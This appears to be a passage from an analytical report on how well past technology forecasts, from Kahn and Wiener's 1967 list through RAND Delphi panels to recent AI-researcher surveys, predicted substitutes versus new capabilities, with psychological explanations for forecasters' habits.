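Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the hundred items once the century was over. Eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each one independently on a five-point scale:

1. Bingo: a truly remarkable prediction that came true.
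2. Okay: a good prediction that came true.
3. Not yet: it has not happened but still might.
4. Oops: just wrong.
5. What?: as in "What were they thinking?"

An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred passed, roughly half of what Kahn and Wiener had expected. They were badly overconfident, but it is harder to say whether they were bad forecasters because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody in 1967 asked other experts to judge the same hundred items for comparison.

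Albright also grouped the items into nine fields, including defence, materials, aerospace and health. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half at most in any other field. If, for illustration, 20 of the hundred items belonged to computers and communication, 16 of those would be correct, leaving 29 correct items among the other 80, or 36 percent.

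Albright attributes the high score for computing and communication to trends that forecasters could extend, since the equipment was already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967. Fye (2013) examined another collection of forecasts and also found more accuracy for computers and robots, but could not determine why from the data. If Albright is right, the high score is little evidence of whether forecasters can foresee new uses. They could infer from falling prices that people would buy more computing, but not what people would do with it. "Pervasive business use of computers", one of the best-rated items, would have come true whether businesses used computers for payroll or for something nobody had thought of.

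### The best and worst items

Muehlhauser reprints the four items the panel rated best and the four it rated worst. The third column shows this report's own sorting of those items by whether a rich government could have bought the same result in 1966.

| No. | Item | What it replaces or adds | Panel's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | Cheap, high-capacity communication, local and worldwide | Existing tool: telephone and telegraph | Among the best |
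| 74 | Pervasive business use of computers | Human role: clerks | Among the best |
| 82 | Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Existing tool: transmitters on the ground | Among the best |
| 1 | Lasers for measuring, cutting, communication and other uses | Mostly existing tools | Among the best |
| 79 | Cheap and reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles | New capability | Among the worst |
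| 27 | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining, power and other uses | Mostly existing tools: dynamite, diggers | Among the worst |
| 19 | Human hibernation for hours or days | New capability | Among the worst |
| 35 | Human hibernation for months or years | New capability | Among the worst |

Some of these items are borderline. Office computers replaced punched-card machines as well as clerks. Governments could already dig harbours, so digging one with a nuclear bomb was mainly a way to do an old task with a bigger explosive. The same item also included extreme temperatures and pressures, which were partly new.

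Three of the four worst items predicted new capabilities that did not arrive, and none of the four best clearly predicted one. These eight items cannot give a hit rate for each type, because they are the extremes of a list of a hundred and the two on hibernation are nearly the same forecast. But they do show that two leading forecasters imagined more than substitutes, as Mokyr argued in his reply to Rosenberg.

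The mood of the 1960s may have encouraged them. *Back to the future again*, a review of Steven Schnaars's book *Megamistakes*, calls the decade an especially strange one for American forecasting, when car makers spent millions on jet-powered cars.

### How much depends on the grader

Other people have scored the same hundred items and reached very different totals. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, tried to grade strictly and found that 49 percent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. The science journalist Rantanen (2007) counted only about 20. He refused credit for lasers because people used them less than Kahn and Wiener had predicted, although Albright's panel had rated that item among the four best.

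Much of this disagreement comes from vague wording. According to Muehlhauser, Albright's panel agreed closely about satellite broadcasts but was divided over items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Forecasts of new capabilities may be especially hard to grade, because forecasters have no existing product to refer to. To compare them fairly with forecasts of substitutes, the same graders would need to mark both, preferably without knowing which type they were marking.

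Forecasters also seem to grade their own forecasts more generously than outsiders do. Hines reports that his and his colleagues' forecasts were about 67 percent accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 percent. Outside graders have usually given lower marks, though the self-graders may have made easier forecasts. Rantanen cites a 1996 review by Japan's Science and Technology Agency, which found that 26 percent of the 588 developments in a 1970–71 survey had happened, as had 21 percent of the 549 in a 1976 survey.

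### American forecasts from 1890 to 1940

Other American forecasts had a record similar to Kahn and Wiener's. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans published in those years with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* breaks the results down into 18 areas of technology. In the median area, 45 percent of forecasts were right, the same as Albright's total. Housing had the lowest share, with 18 percent of 22 forecasts right, and new materials had the highest, with 78 percent of 18.

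Wise found that technical expertise made forecasts only slightly more accurate, and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were as accurate as predictions of change. This is evidence against the idea that forecasters fail mainly by being too conservative, since predictions of change should then have been more accurate.

But Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself. This supports Rosenberg's narrower point that people struggle to foresee what successful inventions will do. Wise's finding doesn't show that they struggle most with new capabilities, because the effects of a substitute can be just as hard to foresee, as Clarke's remark about parking lots suggests.

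A subcommittee of the United States government's National Resources Committee tried to forecast both inventions and their effects in *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937). William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, directed the work. The report ran to 450,000 words, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*

Any score for such a report depends on how the scorer treats its omissions. The BBC was already broadcasting television in June 1937, so a forecaster who left television out would have overlooked something that existed. Omitting nuclear power is different, because chemists did not discover that uranium atoms could split until December 1938. Clarke would call this omission a failure of imagination, but a forecaster in 1937 could not have learned that fact by thinking about jobs or tools.

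Ogburn carefully compared new inventions with existing tools. Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* reprints a 1947 passage in which he considered a machine that would receive a newspaper by radio and print it at home. He had good reason to be unsure how much people would use it, because a newspaper from a central press was already cheap, though slow to reach farms. News did eventually reach homes electronically, but mostly on screens.

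### RAND's panels of experts

RAND ran a more systematic study in 1963 and 1964 using the Delphi method, which collects expert opinion through anonymous questionnaires. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the method was meant to avoid the problems of meetings, where one forceful person can sway everyone else. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes six panels, including ones on scientific breakthroughs, automation, space and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who replied, about half were RAND staff or consultants.

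The panels answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel's went like this:

1. The panellists listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years.
2. The organisers reduced the answers to 49 items. Each panellist estimated the chance that each item would arrive in various periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which it had an even chance. They then took the median year for the panel.
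3. The organisers announced where the panel agreed, and asked people who differed to explain why.
4. They circulated the majority opinion on the remaining items with the dissenters' reasons, and asked for dates again.

The panel's median date for wide use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000, and then to 1983. The organisers had reworded the question and the panel's membership had partly changed, so new arguments may not have caused the whole shift. Across the study, the range of answers to repeated questions typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. This convergence isn't evidence of accuracy, and the National Research Council notes a concern that the method suppresses useful information for the sake of a group opinion.

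The automation panel's final list had 25 items, ordered by median date. The panel expected at least the first 19 by 2000, so it is fair to score them at that date. The sorting and scoring in this table are this report's own.

| Type | Arrived by 2000 | Had not arrived by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role (12 items) | Credit checks through a direct link from shop to bank; simple teaching machines; automatic libraries; automatic searches for legal information; automated rapid transit | Loss of a quarter of current jobs to office and service automation; sophisticated teaching machines; grammatical translation; widespread automatic management decisions; interpretation of medical symptoms; household and refuse-collecting robots; tax collection by computers with access to all business records |
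| Existing tool (3 items) | Ten times more investment in computers for process control; electronic artificial limbs and aids for the blind | Predictive tracking of all aircraft |
| New capability (0 items) | None | None |
| Hard to place (4 items) | Education as a respectable pastime | Computers motivated by "education"; a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests; a universal language that grows out of automated communication |

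Five of the twelve replacements for a human role, or 42 percent, had arrived. Some of the decisions are debatable. The link from shop to bank replaced a telephone call as well as a clerk, and whether simple teaching machines were in wide use by 2000 depends on whether school software counts. Reversing one verdict would change the rate to 33 or 50 percent. The three existing tools are too few for a meaningful rate. The count of replacements would rise to eight of twelve in 2026, because AI models now translate grammatically, tutor students and interpret symptoms.

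The list has almost no new capabilities. Of the six later items, only a direct link between a person's brain and a computer is clearly one. This is weaker evidence that forecasters think in terms of jobs than it may seem, because the question was about automation, which means getting machines to do people's work.

RAND's science panel was asked about breakthroughs and listed many new capabilities, including growing new limbs, controlling the weather, raising intelligence with drugs and modifying gravity. Both the science and space panels listed a long coma as a form of time travel, three years before Kahn and Wiener listed hibernation. The panels had different members, but the contrast suggests that the kind of forecast people make depends heavily on the question they are asked.

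The science panel's forecasts of new capabilities had mixed results. It expected limited weather control by 1990 and general immunisation against bacteria and viruses by 1994, but neither happened. Its median date for correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes was 2000, and that year French doctors reported that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of infants with a severe inherited disease. The panel gave gravity control an even chance of being achieved by 2063, so that forecast hasn't failed yet.

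Thinking about jobs also shaped the automation panel's expectations for society. Almost everyone on the panel thought automation would cause very serious unemployment, and a third expected social upheaval. In 2000, American unemployment was about 4 percent. The panel had considered the work that machines might create, and it rated new types of employment as one of the best remedies. But it apparently did not expect enough new jobs to appear without deliberate effort.

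### Forecasts that nobody made

A hit rate is the share of forecasts that came true. To find out whether forecasters missed new capabilities, a researcher needs the share of important technologies that someone had forecast. Suppose that 45 forecasts on a list of 100 come true, a hit rate of 45 percent, and that 40 of those concern important technologies. At that same hit rate, the forecasters would have covered two-thirds of the important technologies if there were 60 in all, but only a tenth if there were 400.

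A list of forecasts leaves out the developments that nobody forecast, so they can't be scored. Pool's collection of telephone predictions had the same problem. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs". Their opening question made such breakthroughs even harder to anticipate because it asked about urgent needs, and people can list only needs they already feel, which in 1963 didn't include a web page.

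Rantanen started from about 20 successes on Kahn and Wiener's list, subtracted something for innovations the list lacked, and concluded that roughly 10 percent of the future is predictable. But he did not count the missing innovations, and his main example of one was the personal computer, although item 84 on the list was a home computer.

A better method is to count in reverse, starting with the technologies that mattered in 2000, searching the old lists for each one, and asking the usual four questions about it. A few precautions would keep the count fair:

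1. Take the technologies from a source that somebody compiled for another purpose, such as statistics on household spending, so that the researcher can't choose famous surprises.
2. Decide whether each main use was new before looking at any forecast.
3. Ask someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study to search the lists.
4. Leave out inventions that depended on a scientific discovery nobody had yet made.

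The next table shows the results of searching for seven technologies among the 136 items in the final lists of RAND's science, automation, space and weapons panels. The technologies were hand-picked to show how the method works, so the table gives no rate.

| Main use in 2000 | Was it new? | In RAND's final lists? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying by card, with the bank approving at once | No | Yes |
| Searching a distant store of documents | Partly, because it was instant | Yes, as a central data store with wide access |
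| Replacing a failing heart | Yes | Yes, as new organs by transplant |
| Calling a person wherever they happen to be | Mostly | No |
| Writing to people by computer | No, but far faster than post | No |
| Finding one's position anywhere to within metres | Yes | No |
| Identifying a person from a trace of blood | Yes | No |

The search found both successes and failures in forecasting new capabilities. It also found a failure on e-mail, which mostly did the work of letters and telegrams. If a proper count showed the same pattern, forecasters would be missing some of both substitutes and new capabilities. They might still do worse on new capabilities, but a larger sample would be needed to tell.

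The score also depends on which version of a list the researcher searches. The automation panel's early suggestions included pocket-sized high-speed computers and a permanent telephone number for each person, which together come close to the mobile phone. The final list of 25 includes newspapers printed at home but neither of these. A scorer who read only the final list would record a miss for an idea that someone on the panel had suggested and the process had dropped.

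Another possible reason the space panel left out satellite navigation is that it already existed. The US Navy had been launching navigation satellites since 1960. But the panel also did not mention their later use by drivers and hikers, who would not have known in 1964 that they needed satellite navigation.

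## Forecasts of artificial intelligence since 1957

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to make machines do what people do by thinking, so one would expect their forecasts to list jobs, as RAND's automation panel did. Such a list doesn't by itself show that they overlooked anything. A better test is whether they judged those jobs correctly and whether AI later did important things that their lists left out.

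### Simon and Newell's four predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, spoke at a banquet of operations researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations make decisions. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell of RAND. The published version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
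2. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

The first three forecasts were about tasks that people already did. The fourth would give psychologists a new kind of theory, which they could run and compare with a person's behaviour, without replacing anyone. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised the speech.

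According to AGIRecord, a website that scores AI forecasts, Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997. His broadest claim had no deadline. He said that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Taken literally, this limits machines to the kinds of problems people have already worked on.

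Simon later predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord attributes the line to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, while *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to *The New Science of Management Decision*, first published in 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and the prediction had not come true by either date.

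Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests one reason for such optimism. Some early researchers thought they would soon learn how the human mind worked, and could then build a machine that thought the same way.

Other people in the field focused less on replacement. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider complained that people remained in some large computer systems mostly to do what engineers had failed to automate. He proposed a close partnership instead, and hoped that a person and a computer together would think as no human brain had before. Although he accepted that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things, he had forecast a new capability before Simon's 1965 book appeared.

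### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

Simon had predicted that machines would do all work. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated which jobs computers could take over, using a statistical method:

1. They took 702 occupations from American government data, which describe the skills that each one requires.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand as automatable or not.
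3. They chose nine skills that they thought were hard for machines, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion.
4. They used a Gaussian process classifier, which compares an unlabelled occupation with the labelled ones and gives it a higher probability the more it resembles those marked automatable.
5. They counted the workers in occupations with a probability above 70 percent.

Frey and Osborne estimated that technology could automate 47 percent of American jobs, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not predict that 47 percent of workers would lose their jobs. The estimate is less objective than the method makes it look, because it rests on a small group's judgments in 2013 about 70 occupations.

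In *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, Frey and Osborne asked what people would still be good for if machines could drive, serve customers and look through data. Their answer was creativity and social intelligence. They also expected perception and handling objects to limit what machines could do, especially in disorderly places such as homes.

The study could not have identified new capabilities because its data covered only existing occupations. That limit is reasonable for a study of employment, but it makes its 47 percent estimate a poor guide to everything AI might do.

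### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2023

Surveys of AI researchers give a better record, because they include dated predictions about many separate tasks. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 and defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They adapted this definition from an older survey, which Bostrom and Müller (2025) describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The older definition required only that a machine could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also measured AI against tasks that people can do.

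Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about tasks and others about occupations. Anyone who expects machines to do every task better and more cheaply should expect them to be able to do every occupation at about the same time. But the respondents gave very different dates:

| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
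| 2016 | In 45 years | In 122 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. The wording of the questions differed, and only the people asked about occupations first worked through examples such as surgeon and truck driver. Still, this is the closest thing in AI forecasting to an experiment on job-based framing. It suggests that thinking about whole jobs makes people expect AI decades later, though it can't show whether they also overlook new capabilities.

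The 2016 researchers also predicted when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks. Levermore (2023) judged that AI could do ten of them by early 2023, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts. The table gives some of the median forecasts he used.

| Task | Even chance by | Met by early 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Yes |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | No |
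| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2, using only the screen | 2021 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | About 2022 | No |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2026 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | Yes |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2026 | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | No |
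| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | No |

Levermore concluded that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. He gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

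Levermore thought the experts had done fairly well, but a forecaster who gave every task the same 28 percent chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. The experts had a good idea of how many tasks AI would master, but their views on which ones added very little. Levermore's method was somewhat unfair to them because he usually rounded their probabilities down.

### Uses that the task lists left out

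The 2016 list consisted mostly of human work. Of its 32 task descriptions, 17 compare the machine with people, and another six use a standard set for human work, such as a place in the pop charts. The remaining nine are mostly technical problems, such as learning to sort long lists, and none is clearly beyond what a government could have paid people to do. In 2023, Grace and colleagues added seven tasks from the work of electricians, programmers, security engineers, AI researchers and mathematicians.

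Even so, the lists left out many human tasks. People use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to edit letters, summarise long reports and learn chemistry, and for company. Neither list includes these uses, although editors, clerks, tutors and friends did these things for people in 2016. RAND's panel had already named sophisticated teaching machines in 1964. These omissions are substitutes for human tasks, so they don't support the claim that forecasters miss new capabilities.

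A more serious omission was the possibility that one program would do so many of the tasks. Respondents gave separate dates for translating, writing essays, answering questions and programming, but a single language model learned to do them all. High-level machine intelligence covers a machine that is better than people at everything, but no milestone described one that was passable at nearly everything, which is roughly what the public got in 2022. Aiken made a similar mistake in 1956, when he doubted that one computer could both solve equations and make out bills.

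### Job-based milestones in 2026

Forecasters were still using jobs as milestones in 2026, even when they disagreed about the date by more than twenty years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of AI experts, and of people with strong forecasting records, in April and May. They dated an AI system that meets two conditions:

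- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that would happen, the experts gave a median date of 2050 and the superforecasters 2047.

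In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They define it roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. All of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) included an earlier milestone, the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

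The two groups answered different questions, and the panel answered half a year earlier. Between the two forecasts, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. This estimate was the biggest reason for Lifland and colleagues' new forecast. They inferred from it a speed-up due to AI that their own model had given less than a 4 percent chance.

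All these milestones are human roles, and the panel's forecasts of time horizons also measure a task by how long it takes a skilled person. But the panel answered one question that did not involve jobs, about how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies. Experts assigned 35 percent to the level of electricity, "the technology of the century". This question doesn't frame AI as a substitute for people, but it doesn't specify any capability either.

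Lifland and colleagues use a human role to define their milestone, but they are concerned with the pace of research after AI reaches it. They point out that making AI progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. So a forecaster who uses a job-based milestone may expect more than a replacement for the job.

### Machines that design machines

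The idea behind their concern is an old one. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

1. Suppose that a machine can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
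4. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He started from a human job, designing machines, and arrived at something that no human workforce could do. Thinking about the job helped him to imagine more than a substitute for the person doing it, as it had helped Turing when he analysed the work of the human computer.

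The argument depends most on the fourth step. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each new machine halves the time for the next. The redesigns would take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and any number of them would fit into four years. But if the easy improvements run out and each redesign takes twice as long as the last, progress slows even though machines do all the work. Of the researchers surveyed in 2016, 29 percent thought the argument was probably right, and half thought it was probably wrong. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) reported that AI was becoming an integral part of research at leading AI companies, and that some observers saw this as a sign that full automation was on the way.

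Other writers emphasise advantages of AI that no human worker has. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom pointed out that digital minds could run much faster than brains, make exact copies of themselves and share memories directly. Dwarkesh Patel argued in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025) that people neglect these collective advantages because they think about how clever a single AI will be. On this view, a company could train one excellent AI manager and copy it into every branch.

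Even forecasters who take seriously the fact that AI models can be copied tend to convert the copies into a number of workers. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a company runs 200,000 copies of a model. The scenario equates these with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Unlike the comparison of ENIAC with 2,400 people, it states the speed separately from the number of workers.

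### Theorems and software

Of the tasks on these lists, AI researchers most clearly overestimated the time until AI could prove theorems. In 2023 the task they placed furthest away, at 27 years, was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

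According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in a language that lets programs check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several such programs.

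The Riemann proof did not strictly meet the 2023 milestone, which required AI to solve a problem "without more input from humans". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof did meet the looser standard in Murphy and colleagues' question.

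Proving theorems is a human task, but this proof also passed the test of newness used for railways and lasers, because a rich government could not have bought it in 2025. Mathematicians had tried to find one for more than a century and a half without success. Simon and Newell had named the general task in 1957, and Grace and colleagues had named this kind of problem in 2023. A forecast that describes a human role can therefore include something that no human has managed to do.

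Forecasters predicted that AI would write software, a job people already did, and AI wrote simple programs about three years before the median forecast.

These forecasts were right that AI would take over more intellectual work, but often wrong about when and in what order. Simon's date for chess was decades too early, and the 2016 survey's date for laundry was also too early. Frey and Osborne listed creativity among the barriers to automation, but AI later helped find a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics. All of these mistakes concern substitutes for human tasks, which forecasters supposedly anticipate well.

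### Protein structures

A list of jobs can leave out capabilities such as predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does in the body. Biologists find the shape by experiment, for example by growing a crystal of the protein and passing X-rays through it. This can take months or years for a single protein.

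In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, predicted the shapes of many proteins from the order of their amino acids, often about as accurately as an experiment. By July 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every one that scientists had catalogued. Experimenters had deposited fewer than 200,000 structures in the main public archive over half a century.

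Finding one protein structure was an old task, but it is harder to say whether finding 200 million was a new capability. If each experiment cost $100,000, for illustration, the whole set would cost $20 trillion, about as much as the American economy produced in 2019. Extreme cost did not make 40,000 transatlantic telephone calls a new capability, so cost alone should not make the protein database one. But some proteins will not form usable crystals at any price, and the experiments would have taken far too long for any government to have the whole collection in 2022. The database was therefore at least partly a new capability.

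Neither the 2016 nor the 2023 task list includes predicting protein structures. The omission is harder to excuse in 2016, because by 2023 the database already existed. Biologists had been pursuing this goal for decades and had held a regular contest in it since 1994. Forecasters could have learned of it by asking biologists which problems they could not solve.

A forecaster in 2016 who said that AI would not replace structural biologists within ten years would have been right, but would have missed AlphaFold's database of predicted protein structures. The predictions vary in reliability, and structural biologists still do experiments, often starting from a prediction.

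## Why forecasters describe new technology as a substitute

One explanation for why forecasters describe new technology as a substitute is that only existing work has a known price. In 2016, a forecaster could look up the salaries of structural biologists, but not the price of a database of 200 million protein structures, because nobody had ever bought one. Other explanations are the crude state of early inventions, the way people imagine new things, and the rewards for copying what workers already do. These explanations fit different cases, and more than one can be true.

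### What a forecaster can calculate

Suppose that a company can rent a machine for $100,000 a year, and that the machine can do the work of its ten clerks, who earn $30,000 each. The saving is easy to calculate:

10 × $30,000 − $100,000 = $200,000 a year

The company could instead use the machine to sell a service that nobody has offered before. Its income from the service would be the price multiplied by the number of customers, but both are unknown. If the price could be from $1 to $50 and the service could attract from 100 to 100,000 customers, the income could be anything from $100 to $5 million.

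Suppose, for simplicity, that the service earns either $5 million or nothing. With a 10 percent chance of success, the average income is $500,000, which leaves $400,000 after the rent, twice the saving on clerks. With a 2 percent chance, the average income equals the rent. The better choice depends on a probability that the manager has no data to estimate. A forecaster who has to justify a number will also prefer to write about the saving on clerks.

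In this calculation, a machine that replaces the clerks can't save more than the $300,000 they earn. The forecast will be too low if cheap clerical work leads people to want much more of it, as happened when computers made calculation cheap.

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives several reasons why managers prefer projects that substitute machines for workers. A company that uses a machine for one existing task can measure the improvement with a simple comparison and needn't redesign the rest of its business. Labour is the largest item in almost every company's budget. Managers can also often cut costs on their own, but they need new customers to expand a market.

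The economic explanation fits the office phonograph best. Its promoter could compare a stenographer's wage with the rent of two machines, but nobody could estimate what recorded songs would earn until a dealer fitted phonographs with coin slots and counted the money. The explanation doesn't account for why Bell's lawyers dismissed the laser, since telephone calls also had a known price, or why Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion, which would have saved hardly any wages.

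### Crude inventions and missing parts

Rosenberg looked for the causes in the inventions themselves. One cause is that a new device usually works badly at first, and people judge it by that early performance. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that gas turbines were impractical for aircraft because they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while existing engines weighed just over one. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee's estimate was almost forty times too high, even though it had a familiar engine to compare the turbine with.

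Another cause is that an invention may need others that don't exist yet, as the laser needed better glass fibre. Generators made electricity cheaper from the early 1880s, and aluminium makers benefited almost at once. Other factories had to wait for suitable motors, and often had to rearrange the whole building to get the full benefit. The share of American factories using electric power rose from 25 percent in 1910 to 75 percent in 1930. A forecaster in 1885 who expected electric motors to replace steam engines would have been right, but could easily have missed the gain from laying out the machines differently.

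Rosenberg's third cause is that people struggle to picture a whole new system, so they fit the new part into the old one. He uses this to explain his railway example and also the telephone, which people first saw as a business instrument for exchanging specific messages, such as the terms of a contract.

Finally, inventors often set out to solve a narrow problem, as the builders of steam pumps did, and the solution turns out to have other uses. Doctors first prescribed beta blockers for two heart conditions, and by the 1990s they were prescribing them for more than twenty conditions, including high blood pressure and alcoholism. The New York Times reported the invention of the transistor in a column of radio news, and the only use it suggested was better hearing aids. Joel Mokyr, replying to Rosenberg, compared such cases to exaptation in biology, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose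 comes to serve another.

These causes fit the laser and the computer well, but most of them would make old and new uses equally hard to foresee. They therefore explain bad forecasts in general better than they explain why forecasters describe new technology as a substitute. Only the difficulty of picturing a whole system leads directly to that description. The causes are also easier to identify afterwards than beforehand. In 1940 the committee could have known that turbines would improve, but not that the improvement would be forty-fold.

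### Aliens with eyes and legs

The psychologist Thomas Ward used the term *structured imagination* for people's tendency to model new ideas on familiar examples. In experiments published in 2002, Ward and his colleagues at Texas A&M University asked 71 students to imagine a planet very different from Earth and to draw an animal that might live there. These are the proportions of drawings with features of Earth animals:

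- 99 percent had at least one standard sense organ, such as eyes.
- 97 percent had at least one standard appendage, such as a leg or a wing.
- 91 percent had matching left and right sides.

Afterwards, 45 of the 71 students mentioned particular Earth animals as influences. Their creatures averaged 3.2 on a seven-point originality scale, compared with 4.3 for the other students' creatures.

Ward's team had asked another 30 students to list the first twenty animals that came to mind. The animals most of them listed were also the ones that most often influenced the drawings. The researchers suggested that people start from the first example they think of because inventing something takes so much mental effort. Humans were an exception. Only one of the 30 students listed them, but 12 of the 71 based their alien on a human, more than on any other species. Forecasters who picture a machine as a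 worker may be doing something similar, though the experiment didn't test that.

A second experiment comes closer to forecasting. In it, 135 students designed a tool for intelligent aliens, and 69 of them were told that the aliens had no arms, legs or other limbs. Those 69 relied on Earth tools about as often as the other students (72 percent compared with 64 percent), but they adapted them. Only 23 percent of their tools had handles, compared with 73 percent in the other group, and many had mouthpieces or harnesses instead. They started with a familiar object and removed the part that no longer made sense, much as the idea of a horseless carriage keeps the carriage and removes the horse.

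The team also used imaginary fruit to test whether instructions could weaken the habit. With no special instructions, 66 percent of students relied on Earth fruit or similar plants. That fell only to 62 percent when students were asked to be as creative as possible, but to 48 percent when they were asked to use their wildest imagination and not feel bound by Earth fruit.

Psychologists have found a related habit called functional fixedness, in which people struggle to see a new use for an object that already has a familiar one. In one experiment, Karl Duncker asked people to fix candles to a door and gave them supplies that included tacks and small boxes. The solution was to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. People found it more often when the boxes were empty than when the boxes held the candles and tacks. People in the early radio business showed a similar pattern when they treated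 being overheard as a defect.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to expert forecasters. The students had little reason to care whether their aliens were plausible, while experts may have months, colleagues and data. But expertise doesn't remove the habit of copying familiar examples. Design engineers who had seen an example of a spill-proof cup tended to reuse its features, and similar studies found that people copied examples even when told not to.

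Other researchers have tested or questioned Ward's conclusion:

- Birdsell, in *Creative Cognition*, set a similar drawing task and also found that people relied on familiar creatures.
- *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that the materials in such studies themselves prompt people to think of familiar examples.
- Shen and Gil (2023), in *How to Build a Hybrid*, point out that hybrids don't come from any single familiar thing, but argue that people still build them according to a few set patterns.

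The objection about prompting may make the experiments more relevant to forecasting, because questions to forecasters also prompt particular kinds of answers. RAND, for example, asked one panel about automation and another about scientific breakthroughs.

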